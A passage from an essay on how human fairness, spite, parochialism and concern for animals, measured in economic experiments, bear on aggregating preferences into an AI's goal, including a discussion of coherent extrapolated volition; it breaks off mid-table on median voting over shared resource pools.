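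The result of equal weighting also depends on where the makers draw the boundaries between societies. If they counted Harbour as three cities with the same norm, the stranger's share would rise from $36.50 to $41.75 without anyone changing their mind. This problem arises in practice, because the Achuar and Quichua live in one village and could count as one society or two. Weighting by population avoids it, since nobody's influence then depends on how the makers group people.

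The makers could instead give each society its own agent. That works well when both passengers come from the same place. But if one is from Upriver and the other from Harbour, the split depends on whose agent responds first. The Harbour agent would give the Upriver passenger $47, while the Upriver agent would give the Harbour passenger $26. These figures are a guess, because dictators may treat foreigners differently from strangers in their own society.

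Many people would also disagree with their own society's agent. Some people in Upriver would split the money evenly and some in Harbour would keep it all, and the survey suggests that differences within a society are larger than the difference between the two averages. Letting each traveller set the split would respect the owners' differences, but the sleeping passenger's share would then depend on whose agent happened to respond first.

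### When the institutions change

*Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, which opens a book on the second round, describes fairness norms as developing together with markets, world religions and denser populations. If this is right, people are fair to strangers partly because they live among institutions that reward fairness and punish unfairness. An advanced AI might change those institutions. For example, if AI agents did all the buying and selling, people might rarely deal with strangers directly.

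Nobody knows how much fairness would survive if people relied less on markets. Taken literally, Henrich's figures imply that if the share of calories people bought fell from 100% to 50%, gifts in the dictator game would fall by about 8.5 percentage points. But the figures come from comparing communities at one time, not from following any community as it changed. People may also keep a norm after its original purpose has gone. The link between markets and offers remained when the researchers controlled for how severely each population punished low offers, which suggests that many people had come to value fairness for its own sake.

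Any decline might also be slow to appear. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in the United States in which young children played rather selfishly, became more generous over their first two decades and changed little after that. Adults who grew up dealing with strangers might therefore stay fair all their lives, while their children never learned to be. If an AI kept updating its target from adults' choices, those choices would show no decline for perhaps twenty years, and the AI would then gradually become less fair as the adults did.

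The AI's makers could prevent this by fixing the target permanently. Doing so today would protect the current level of fairness, but the AI couldn't follow people if they later came to care more about strangers. Henrich thinks that communities before farming had neither markets nor world religions and probably cared little about fairness to strangers. A target fixed then would have preserved that attitude.

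Even a permanent target needs a rule for new situations, and people may not have one. When the Orma played a public goods game, they recognised it as a *harambee*, their local collection for projects such as a school or a road, and wealthier people contributed more, as they are expected to in a real one. They saw no such resemblance in the ultimatum game, and wealth made no difference to their offers. In other experiments, students contributed less to a public good when researchers described it as a joint investment than as a contribution to a social event, although the payoffs were the same. Dividing the output of an automated economy doesn't closely resemble a whale hunt, a village collection or an investment. If the makers of an AI asked people how it should divide that output, the answers could depend heavily on which comparison the question brought to mind.

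## People who pay to harm others

In most of the games so far, the worst a player can do to someone else is keep or take their money. Other experiments let people make someone poorer without getting any richer themselves, and many do, even when they have to pay. If the makers of an AI built its goal from everyone's preferences, they would have to decide what to do with preferences for harming others.

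### Burning other people's money

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), 116 people, mostly students, played in groups of four. They first placed bets over ten rounds. Two players in each group got more money to bet with, and later a gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could see this on their screens. The favoured players ended up with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each player could then pay between 2p and 25p per pound to destroy any of the others' money anonymously.

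In the main sessions, 62.5% of the players destroyed some of the others' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Raising the price of destroying money from 2p to 10p made almost no difference. Misunderstanding can't explain much of this, because 58% of the players who had heard a spoken explanation and seemed to understand the rules still destroyed others' money.

Most players destroyed at least as much of the richest player's money as of anyone else's. Players who had not received a gift were also more inclined to destroy gifts than winnings from bets. Those who had received gifts seem to have expected an attack and retaliated in advance.

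These rates are unusually high. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed money in about 30% of the cases where they could. The figure was 23% in money-burning games like this one.

An agent that maximised the average person's Fehr-Schmidt preferences would burn money too. Suppose Ruth has $50 of credit, the other passenger has $100, and the agent can cancel a dollar of the other passenger's credit by giving up 25 cents of Ruth's. With an envy weight of 0.43, being $50 behind takes 21.5 off Ruth's score, so her score is 28.5 if the agent does nothing. If the agent spends $16.67 of her credit to cancel $66.67 of the other passenger's, both have $33.33 and her score rises to 33.33. The agent would do this even though it destroys more than half of their combined credit.

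### Destruction between equals

Unfairness gave Zizzo and Oswald's players a reason to burn money. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove that reason with the joy-of-destruction game. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by rating magazine advertisements, and both members of a pair could expect to earn the same. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings, at no cost and for no gain.

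In the open version, students could see exactly what their partner had done, and they destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions. In the hidden version, each student also lost a random amount of earnings, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of the damage their partner had caused. Students then destroyed something in 39.4% of decisions. These are shares of decisions, not people, and the same few students made them over eight or ten rounds.

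Destruction jumped in the last round of both versions, when the victim could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that fear of retaliation, not kindness, had restrained the students in the open version. Revenge doesn't explain the destruction in the hidden version well, because students who had just suffered heavy losses destroyed no more than others.

The students could destroy money for free, but many people will also pay to do it. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, ran a single-round version with 120 people in southern Namibia, most of them herders. Each had 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wages, and could pay one dollar to destroy five of an anonymous partner's. Thirty-two percent did so.

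The participants came from two areas with the same language, ethnic group and religion but different soils. Where pasture was scarce, 40% destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23.3% where pasture was better. People in the two areas contributed about equally in a public goods game, and the amount a person contributed didn't predict whether they would destroy their partner's money. A developer who measured only cooperation would have missed the difference in destructive behavior.

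### Spite and fear

A quarter of these herders said they expected their partner to destroy their money, and 81% of that quarter destroyed their partner's. Among those who expected no attack, 22% in the poorer area and 7% in the better one destroyed money. Prediger and colleagues asked about expectations only after people had chosen, so some may have excused their own attack by claiming they had expected one.

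Fear can lead people to attack even if they have no wish to harm anyone. Suppose a herder has average envy (0.43) and guilt (0.29). If the partner attacks, hitting back costs a dollar but closes a gap of four, for a net gain of 4 × 0.43 − 1 = 0.72. If the partner does nothing, attacking costs a dollar and puts the herder four dollars ahead, for a loss of 1 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.16. Attacking is therefore the better choice if the herder thinks the partner is more than 75% likely to attack. Two AI agents that maximised this formula might leave each other alone or ruin each other, depending only on what each expected the other to do.

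Experimenters can remove the fear of attack by letting only one player destroy money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews four such experiments, in which 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5% of people destroyed money. In the experiment with the 4% result, about half of the participants destroyed money when both players could. When the experimenters let players block an attack, most of those who had chosen to attack chose to defend themselves instead.

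The largest study, *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024), offered 4,243 Slovak adults the chance to pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of another person's money. When deciding alone, 13% would do it even if the other person had chosen not to harm them. The share rose to 21% when people decided in anonymous groups of three and the experimenters carried out one member's choice at random, without revealing whose it was.

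In a later sample of Slovak adults, people could also pay 20 cents to give the other person an extra euro, and the other person could do nothing. Only 3.3% destroyed money, while 14.7% gave and 82% did neither. With the cover of a group, 5.2% destroyed money. Bauer and colleagues think that games in which people can only do harm may exaggerate how many want to. Similarly, people in the dictator game gave less once they could also take.

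Probably the best available estimate is that about 3% of people will pay to harm a stranger who has done nothing and poses no threat. That estimate applies only to small sums in one country, and such behaviour can disappear easily. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which 22% of participants destroyed money, but none did if they had hugged beforehand.

### Punishing people who contribute

Revenge is a stronger motive than unprovoked spite. Karakostas and colleagues found that players attacked in 60% of decisions in vendetta games, where players take turns and can pay to take from each other. But people also pay to punish rule-breakers, which can benefit everyone.

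Suppose Anna again plays the four-player public goods game, where paying in her $10 leaves her $5 worse off. If the other players would fine her $6 for keeping the money, she does better by paying in. But if Dan, who pays in nothing, would also fine her $6 for paying in, the two fines cancel out and she is better off keeping her money.

In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with punishment in 16 cities around the world. In some places, people punished only those who contributed little. In others, they punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some participant groups this cancelled the benefit of punishment for cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. An AI that copied how people punish could therefore support cooperation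 in one city and undermine it in another.

In *Who punishes?*, Andrews describes antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. This fits what Dan does but doesn't explain why he does it. He may resent Anna for making him look bad, or be retaliating against her for a fine in an earlier round. Bauer and colleagues note that some players in the 16 cities attacked people they expected to punish them.

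An experiment in Japan, which Jeon and Mago also review, shows how punishment can depend on a norm. During the Covid pandemic, participants paid to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open after the government asked them to close. When participants learned that a shop had taken safety precautions or was close to bankruptcy, they reduced donations no more than usual. If they had simply enjoyed doing harm, this information should have made little difference.

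### What 1% could demand

Even a tiny spiteful minority could ruin an AI's target under the wrong aggregation rule. Thomas Cederborg raised this objection to one way of implementing coherent extrapolated volition, and Yudkowsky accepted it in a 2023 note on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*.

The objection concerns a bargaining procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for settling disagreements between moral theories. The parties negotiate as if in a parliament, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. When the parties are people, this looks fair, because everyone has the same chance. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* describes a money-burning experiment that used a similar lottery on a small scale. Each participant decided how much of the others' money to destroy, and the experimenter carried out one randomly chosen person's decisions.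 Almost half of the participants chose to burn money.

Suppose 99% of people want much the same good future, Heaven, while 1% want Hell for everyone but themselves. To an ordinary person, Heaven is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0 and Hell is worth −100. A lottery with a 99% chance of Heaven and a 1% chance of Hell is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore offer not to create Hell in return for all the world's resources, and everyone else does better by accepting.

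The table shows what the lottery is worth to an ordinary person for different numbers of spiteful people and different kinds of Hell. The last row uses 3.3%, the share of Slovak adults who paid to destroy a stranger's euro.

| Share who would create Hell | Hell 10 times as bad as Heaven is good | 100 times as bad | 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.001 |
| 1% | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
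| 3.3% | 0.64 | −2.33 | −32.03 |

Paying 20 cents to cost someone a euro is very different from wanting them to suffer terribly. When Bauer and colleagues let students destroy a donation to their own university, at most 2% did so in any version of the experiment. Nobody knows how many people would create Hell if they could, but if Hell could be bad enough, even one in a thousand would be too many.

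A selfish 1% would have much less power. If they took everything and left the others with nothing, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to everyone else, so the selfish group could demand only about 1% of Heaven's value. Spite is so powerful here because the same resources can harm people far more than they can benefit them.

The spiteful group doesn't need to bargain skilfully either. Suppose they value every outcome at the negative of its value to an ordinary person. The lottery is then worth +0.01 to them, so they will refuse any agreement that leaves the others with more than −0.01.

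Yudkowsky wrote that Cederborg's point is more than enough reason not to start from this lottery. He also wrote that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition, and that humans at their current level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to anyway.

The proposal deliberately lets strong preferences outweigh weak ones. Arbital argues that a few people who strongly oppose hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since most others would gain little from hurting them. But people who badly want to create Hell also have strong preferences, and a rule that weighs preferences only by strength would treat both groups the same way.

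Bargaining from the world as it is would remove the threat of Hell, but the spiteful group could still veto any change. Because they want the opposite of what everyone else wants, they would veto every improvement, and the AI could do nothing.

### The same 1% under voting and adding up

In a population of 100 with one spiteful person, Heaven beats Hell 99 to 1 in a majority vote. Adding up everyone's utilities also gives the right answer in most cases. The other 99 people's utilities total 99 in Heaven and −9,900 in Hell, so the spiteful person would have to prefer Hell by more than 9,999 to change the result. Relative utilitarianism rules this out because nobody's preference can count for more than 1, and Heaven wins by 99 to 1.

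An AI that samples from people's choices is less safe. If it follows a randomly chosen person's choice on each question, it creates Hell 1% of the time, and the expected value for everyone else is again −0.01. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, training on pooled ratings would carry the same risk, so the problem isn't limited to hypothetical parliaments.

Voting and adding up preferences are more likely to fail when many people want to harm a few. Suppose an AI adds up the preferences of a million people like the Slovak adults, and it could destroy €1 belonging to one stranger. If each of the 33,000 spiteful people would pay at most 20 cents to destroy it, their preferences total €6,600, far more than the stranger's euro. The stranger is safe only because 147,000 others would each pay 20 cents to help, for a total of €29,400.

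A disliked person may have fewer defenders. Jeon and Mago report that adolescents in eastern Slovakia were more than twice as likely to copy a peer's destructive choice when the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers behaved peacefully, this discrimination almost disappeared. In an American experiment, both Republicans and Democrats destroyed more money when they knew the other person's politics. If enough people are hostile to a minority, they can win a vote to harm it, and adding up everyone's preferences can give the same result.

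Discussion may make people less likely to pay to harm others. When Bauer and colleagues had groups of three students reach a joint decision, only 2% of the groups paid to harm someone who had left them alone. In the few groups where most members had wanted to do harm, 89% decided against it after discussion. But discussion also made groups more selfish. In another game, where players could take €4 from someone to gain €2 for themselves, 55% of groups did so even if the other side cooperated, compared with 46% of students who decided separately as members of a group.

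### Leaving out malicious preferences

A more direct remedy is to ignore malicious preferences. Harsanyi's theorem applies to people's full preferences, but he wanted to leave out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so the hostile part of someone's personality is excluded from the moral community even though the person still belongs to it.

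The philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay. He distinguished it from filtering outcomes, as a constitution does when it protects certain rights however many people want to violate them. Goodin also pointed out that people launder their own preferences. Someone may feel malice and still not want it to influence a public decision. An AI that ignored the malice would then be respecting that person's wishes.

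The filter works well for the 1% who want Hell. If the AI gives no weight to their wish to hurt others, the threat disappears and they keep only their ordinary claims to a good life. But most of the behaviour in the experiments is harder to classify.

Harsanyi's list includes envy, so the AI would ignore the Warwick players who burned gifts that others had received because of their surnames. But their choices suggest they were partly objecting to an unfair procedure, and ignoring that objection would favor whoever benefited from the procedure. Envy and a sense of justice can lead people to pay the same amount to do the same thing, much as Russell found with the two versions of Alice.

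The wish to punish raises a similar problem. If the AI ignored every such wish, it would ignore the players who fine Dan for contributing nothing, and cooperation might collapse. If it counted them all, it would help Dan to fine Anna. Andrews's definition suggests counting a wish to punish only if the target contributed less than the punisher. That works in the laboratory, where everyone can see what each player contributed, but elsewhere people disagree about what others owe. For example, someone in an Au or Gnau village might sincerely regard a very large gift as an attempt to put the recipient in debt.

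The frightened herders' preferences may not need filtering. Most of them would presumably have been content to leave their partners alone if they had felt safe, and an AI that could protect both sides would remove their reason to attack. If it counted their choices as malice, it would misjudge what they wanted.

The AI's makers could borrow a test from the experiments and ask whether someone would still want to harm a person who was no richer, had broken no rule, posed no threat and could be helped just as easily. The last Slovak experiment comes close to this test, and only 3.3% of people failed it. But people who knew about the test could cheat, for instance by claiming that the person they wanted to hurt deserved it.

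Someone also has to decide what counts as malicious. If the AI's makers decide, they impose their own morality, which aggregating preferences was supposed to avoid. If a majority decides, it may classify a minority's anger as malice and its own as justice. Cederborg would instead give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern them. The 99% could then reject Hell, but Dan might also reject the fine.

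Filtering outcomes avoids judging anyone's motives. Suppose no dictator may make other people worse off than they would be if the AI did nothing. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 to an ordinary person, so the spiteful 1% could demand no more than a selfish 1% could. However, a strict version of this rule would also stop the other players from fining Dan.

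## People and animals who have no say

A rule that no dictator may make other people worse off may not protect outsiders, such as the villagers below the ten farms. If they also have no vote, their treatment depends on how much the people whose preferences are counted care about them. Most recipients in the experiments so far came from the same country as the person deciding, and often from the same university. People could care much less about those who are more distant, such as foreigners, animals and people not yet born.

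### Compatriots and foreigners

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, compared how 18,411 people treated compatriots and foreigners online. Each person made twelve decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both are generous but each earns more by keeping everything. Players had ten units, each worth two and a half minutes of the average local wage, and could give any number to a partner, who received double that amount and had the same choice. Some partners came from the player's own nation, some from one of 16 others, and some from a nation the player wasn't told.

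People gave away about four of their ten units on average. They gave more to compatriots than to other partners in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was small, though, at 0.22 standard deviations. If gifts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to someone else only about 56% of the time. People seemed to favour compatriots more than they penalised foreigners.

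Most of the money was imaginary. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid some randomly chosen players real money, and found no significant change in how much people gave or how much they favoured compatriots. Favouritism was also about the same when people knew their choices would appear on a website under a pseudonym. But players expected compatriots to give more, and this expectation was correlated with favouring them. Some of the favouritism may therefore reflect trust in partners who could also give, which doesn't help predict how people treat outsiders who can't give anything back.

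In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) removed that complication in a survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries, conducted mostly by telephone. People imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable local sum, and had to divide all of it between two others with the same standard of living. In some questions, the two were a stranger from their own country and someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. In another, they were a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

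Averaged across countries, people gave the stranger from anywhere $375 and the compatriot $625. The split was almost the same between a compatriot and someone closer, with $381 going to the compatriot and $619 to the closer person. About 26% of people split the money evenly every time. The more distant person's average share ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, but a person's country explained only 8.4% of the variation in answers. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less even-handed, which doesn't fit the idea that markets make people impartial.

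The researchers asked half of the respondents to do what they thought was morally right, and this reduced the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Many people apparently believe they should favour those close to them. An AI developer who asked for people's moral views instead of their wishes would therefore give the AI almost the same target.

The researchers reversed the answers of the 6.8% of respondents who seemed to have understood the question backwards. Most results were very similar without this correction.

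How an AI would use these answers depends on the formula its makers fit to them. Cappelen and colleagues show that if the value of money rises with its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, the ratio of the split equals the ratio of the weights people give the two recipients. A split of $625 to $375 then means that a foreigner has 0.6 times the weight of a compatriot. An AI that maximised this formula would divide the $1,000 as people do. If its makers instead assumed that each extra dollar matters as much as the last, an AI with the same weights would give the compatriot all of it.

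The logarithmic formula could also make an AI very generous to poor foreigners. Suppose the compatriot has $10,000 and the foreigner has $1,000. An extra dollar counts for 1/10,000 if it goes to the compatriot and 0.6/1,000 if it goes to the foreigner, which is six times as much. The AI would give the foreigner the whole $1,000, despite favouring compatriots. The survey doesn't show whether respondents would approve, because they were asked to assume that both recipients were equally well off. It also didn't measure how much of their own money people would give up for either recipient.

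### What people give up for a hen

Albrecht, Krämer and Szech (2017), in *Animal welfare and human ethics*, measured this, but for an animal. They offered 216 people in Bamberg, Germany, most of them students, a choice between money and better living conditions for a laying hen. If a participant gave up the money, the hen went to an organic farm with daylight, soil and much more space; otherwise it stayed in intensive farming at the legal minimum standard. Each person made this choice for 50 sums between €0.50 and €25, and the researchers carried out one of the choices at random. They had reserved a place for each hen on both kinds of farm and left the unused place empty, so nobody could argue that another hen would take it.

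People gave up an average of €14 for the hen, with a median of €11. About 37% refused every sum, so some would have given up more than €25. Another 15% gave up nothing. The researchers excluded 19 people whose answers suggested that they preferred intensive farming or had misunderstood the task. Even if all 19 cared nothing for the hen, the average would have fallen only to about €12.80.

The two farmers who kept the hens said organic farming cost almost exactly €14 more per hen. At least half the participants weren't willing to pay that much, since the median was €11, although Albrecht and colleagues speculate based on the farmers' figure that most would care enough to buy organic in a shop. If participants voted on whether everyone should pay €14 for a hen, organic farming would probably lose. If an AI instead added up what they were willing to pay, the total would about equal the cost,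 and would probably exceed it without the €25 limit. Whether the hens went to an organic farm could therefore depend on how the same preferences were aggregated.

Faunalytics' *Speciesism, Altruism And The Economics Of Animal Welfare* summarises a less encouraging American experiment. Adults would pay an average of $57 to improve the lives of 1,000 farm animals, which is less than 6 cents per animal, compared with €14 for the hen in Germany. Large sums from a small minority raised the average to that level.

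The improvements may not have been comparable, and the researchers had shown the German participants pictures of a hen and told them it was in their care. But a gap this large could also mean that people's concern hardly grows with the number of animals, in which case the animals share a fixed amount of weight, as the villagers did. If each person would pay only $57 in total for farm animals, a country with one animal per person could spend $57 on each, several times the cost of organic farming for a hen. With 1,000 animals per person, it could spend less than 6 cents on each.

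People express more concern for animals than their purchases show. Albrecht and colleagues cite British research in which 30% of people said they preferred ethically produced goods, but such goods had only a 3% share of the market. In *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, Espinosa and Treich surveyed a representative sample of 1,526 French people, with no money at stake, and found strong support for counting animal welfare directly in public decisions and considerable support for giving it at least as much weight as human welfare. People may want a rule that binds everyone and still buy the cheapest eggs while no such rule exists, so the gap between answers and purchases doesn't prove that the answers were insincere.

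Other evidence suggests that most people give animals some moral protection, but much less than they give humans. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes a study in which 918 people considered killing ten healthy individuals to develop a vaccine that would save 100 others of the same species. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), they rated this 2.85 on average for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. About 65% said that no number of lives saved could justify killing the ten humans, but only a minority said the same about animals. An AI that took its standards from these people would give animals some protection, but would sacrifice them far more readily than humans.

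Games offer very little evidence about how much people care about future people. An experimenter can move a hen to a better farm and charge the player for it, but can't deliver money to someone who will be born in 200 years. In the closest substitute, players vote on how much to leave for later groups, but those groups are also living people. Games offer even less evidence about concern for AI systems that might be able to suffer, because nobody knows which systems those would be or what would help them. An AI developer who claimed to know how much weight people give to either group would mostly be guessing.

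### If AI makes everyone richer

Some people expect that people and animals who have no say will do badly even if AI does exactly what people want. Their argument starts from how people spend money now. In 2019, gifts and charity made up about 3.1% of the median American household's spending. Most of the rest went on housing, vehicles and other things for the household, or for family and friends.

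The argument continues that companies will mostly sell AIs that serve their buyers, because few people would hire a worker who served all of humanity instead of them. These AIs will make their owners much richer. People are already many times richer than their ancestors and still spend mainly on themselves and those close to them, so there is little reason to expect more wealth to change this. AI that follows its owners' wishes would therefore lead to more spending in the same pattern.

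This need not be bad for the owners. If everyone is rich, a world in which people spend on themselves may be no worse than one in which they spend on each other. The danger is to those who aren't buying anything. Many people privately admit that they dislike causing animals to suffer, but most people still eat meat because they would find it too hard to give up. Future AI systems could end up in the same position as farm animals if being able to suffer made them more productive or cheaper to train.

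The argument is right that people often don't act on good intentions toward outsiders when doing so has even a fairly small cost. But if wealth multiplies every kind of spending, it multiplies giving too. A household that spends $50,000 and gives away 3.1% of it gives $1,550. If its spending rises a hundredfold and its habits stay the same, it gives $155,000. Whether outsiders gain or lose then depends on how much harm the other $4,845,000 does. Larger homes might do them little harm, but buying a hundred times as many factory-farmed products would do a great deal.

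One reply is that selfish wants will run out long before resources do. A person can eat only so many meals, but someone who wants to reduce suffering everywhere could use almost unlimited money. If so, most spending would eventually go to moral goals, even if people cared about them much less than about their selfish wants. Pessimists answer that people are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give a larger share of their income to charity. That is reasonable evidence about the next doubling of income, but weaker evidence about people a million times richer than anyone today.

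Another reply is that avoiding harm may become cheap. If a machine could make meat without an animal for the same price, a person who cared only slightly about animals would have no reason to buy meat from animals. The experiments on giving support this. The moderately altruistic students in Zurich would pay only 15 cents to give a stranger a dollar, so they would do a lot for outsiders, but only at low prices. Pessimists accept that avoiding harm might become cheap but warn against assuming it will, because some harms might stay useful however advanced the technology became.

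Shopping is also a poor measure of how much people care. Someone might buy cheaper eggs because they think their buying cage-free ones makes no difference to farming as a whole, yet gladly pay more if everyone else had to. A reader commenting on Tomasik in *CEV*, a critique of coherent extrapolated volition, points out that the people who buy factory-farmed meat also pass laws against cruelty to animals. If each person's AI did that person's shopping, it would repeat this failure to coordinate. A single AI that added up everyone's preferences could overcome it, so the pessimistic argument is stronger against AIs that serve individual owners than against one that acts for everybody.

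### A minority that cares a great deal

Yudkowsky replies that a few people who strongly objected to hurting animals could prevent it. This depends on the bargaining model he has in mind, in which people can use most of their influence on the questions that matter most to them. In a vote, those few would lose to a majority who care only a little about cheap meat.

Whether the objectors would succeed depends on how many there are, how much they care and what stopping would cost everyone else. Suppose an AI adds up the preferences of 100 people, and 95 of them each eat chicken that costs $100 a year to produce. These 95 don't care about the chickens, but they would be just as happy with meat from better farms at the same price, so the most they can lose from a switch is the extra cost.

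Estimates of that cost differ widely. *Higher welfare chicken farming is not as expensive as you thought*, a page by the campaign group World Animal Protection, puts it at 6.4% to 13.4% for moving from a factory farm to a better indoor farm, and contrasts this with up to 49% in an industry-funded study. At 6.4%, the 95 people lose $608 a year in total, so the other five must each value the change at more than $121.60. The table gives the amount for other cases.

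| Share of people who object | Extra cost of 6.4% | Extra cost of 13.4% | Extra cost of 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $634 | $1,327 | $4,851 |
| 5% | $122 | $255 | $931 |
| 20% | $26 | $54 | $196 |

People who object to factory farming might well pay $122 a year to end it for 95 others, but far fewer would pay $4,851. If the extra cost fell to zero, even the slightest objection would be enough. Cheaper alternatives would therefore help chickens even if nobody came to care more about them. In the German experiment, 85% of participants gave up something for a hen, which suggests that the objectors might be a large group. The American experiment suggests that they might be few but willing to pay a lot.

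Knowing how much people would pay to protect all farm animals, in a binding decision that applied to everyone, would help settle the disagreement. Neither experiment measured this. The German participants each decided about one hen, and we can't tell from $57 for 1,000 animals what the same person would pay for a billion.

People and animals who have no say also depend on someone else objecting to their suffering. Tomasik worries that people might spread wildlife to other planets, along with the hunger and predation that wild animals endure. He notes that hundreds of organisations work to preserve nature but almost none work to reduce suffering in it. A small minority can protect farm animals because many people already know and dislike what happens to them. Animals whose suffering most people regard as natural, or have never thought about, may have too few defenders to be protected, however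 little others would have to give up.

The reply fails completely if the majority benefits enough from the harm. Arbital considers a case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial people as slaves, and would enjoy it enough to outweigh the strongest objections of the other 10%. Yudkowsky suggests a check. The AI would first work out what everyone would want, and then whether the people who contributed to building it would, on reflection, accept the result. They could only approve or reject it. If they rejected it, the AI would start again, leaving out any wishes that people would pursue without regard for everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down.

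This would protect the artificial people only if the contributors cared about them. It would also give a small group a veto over what everyone else wants, which the proposal was meant to avoid, though a veto is much less dangerous than the power to choose the outcome.

### Counting animals directly

The makers could instead include animals' preferences among those the AI combines. Some advocates want it to extrapolate the wishes of every being that can feel, including any AI systems that can. They compare leaving animals out to building an AI from the wishes of men alone, or of one company's chief executive. Few people would accept leaving women out on the grounds that the men might turn out to care about them. Humans' treatment of farm animals gives even less reason to rely on human goodwill toward animals.

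Arbital gives three reasons against including other mammals. The makers might be wrong that animals matter morally, and counting them from the start would make that mistake permanent. If including animals proved right, people's extrapolated wishes could still include them later. Animals' own extrapolated wishes might also be strange or dangerous, since nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it could think as well as a person. And people who don't care about animals could fairly complain if those who do got their way without using any of their own influence.

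The first reason carries some weight, but leaving animals out could also be a mistake, and a permanent one if they matter and people never come to see it. Advocates of counting animals add that a fair chance that a being can suffer is reason enough to include it. They respond to the second reason that even if predators wanted to go on killing, their prey would be counted too, and would presumably want very much not to suffer.

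The third reason partly depends on who can complain. Arbital notes that other mammals neither sponsor the project nor get angry if it ignores them. Young children and members of uncontacted tribes have no power over the project either, but Arbital would include them because ignoring them seems unkind, they will live in the resulting future, and their relatives might take offence. The first two considerations also apply to many animals, and plenty of people would take offence on animals' behalf. Arbital's remaining argument is that "everyone alive now" is a simple boundary that people could agree on. That may be a good way to avoid a fight over who controls the AI, but it doesn't make the result fair to animals.

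Tomasik argues that any boundary on whose preferences count is arbitrary, whether it leaves out animals, the dead or people who might have been born, and that whoever draws it has already put their own values into the AI. This seems right, and it applies equally to those who would include every animal. Developers who want to avoid imposing their values could ask people where to draw the boundary, but they would first have to decide whom to ask.

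Counting animals would also mean deciding how much each one counts. In a vote of 100 people and 1,000 hens, the hens would outvote the people. Relative utilitarianism, which scores everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, would let ten hens outweigh nine people whenever each faced a choice between their best and worst outcomes. Few of the people in Kahane and Caviola's studies would accept that. The AI's makers could give each hen a smaller weight, but no game can measure that weight, because a hen can't show how much money it would give up for daylight.

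According to Espinosa and Treich, most of the French respondents want public decisions to take account of both animals' welfare and people's concern for it. An AI that simply added the two would double count the animals people care about, so popular animals would do better than unpopular ones that suffer just as much. Its makers could avoid this by leaving out people's concern, since the AI would still count animals' welfare directly.

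Future beings need special treatment because the AI would influence who came to exist. If it aimed to satisfy everyone who would be alive after it acted, it could create vast numbers of artificial minds whose wishes were very easy to satisfy, and neglect everyone else. Advocates of counting all sentient beings propose that the AI should act at each moment on the wishes of those who already exist, and include new beings' wishes once they exist. This removes the incentive to create minds that are easy to please, but it also means that people in the next century would have no direct influence over decisions made in this one, even those they could never reverse.

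Even the advocates aren't sure that makers should attempt this in practice. Political opponents might react by giving animals less protection than they would otherwise have had. An AI designed to care about artificial minds might also create enormous numbers of them and fail to recognise that they were suffering.

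## Experiments in which the rule is chosen by vote

People and animals who have no vote still depend on how others vote. A formula fitted to individual choices predicts that a majority of 60 will vote to take money from a minority of 40, but it may be a poor guide to how people vote. Some experimenters have tested this by holding votes with real money at stake.

### Leaving something for the next group

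In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues had groups of five American online workers draw on a shared pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20 units, worth about a dollar. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for a new group of five. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Later players couldn't reward or punish earlier ones, so a player always earned the most by taking 20 units.

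In the first 20 pools, each player chose how much to take. About 68% of players took 10 units or fewer, but one greedy player could use up what the other four had left. Only four of the 20 first groups left enough for the next one, and no full pool reached a fourth group.

In another 20 pools, each player proposed an amount, and everyone then took the median, the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until the game ended. If three players propose 10 units and two propose 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 units and the pool refills. If each player instead took the amount they had proposed, the group would take 70 units and empty the pool.

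If each of the five players wants to take either 10 or 20 units, a pool from which they take individually survives only when all five take 10. When the median vote decides the amount, three votes for 10 are enough.

| Share of people who hold back | Chance that all five do | Chance that at least three do |
|---|---|---|
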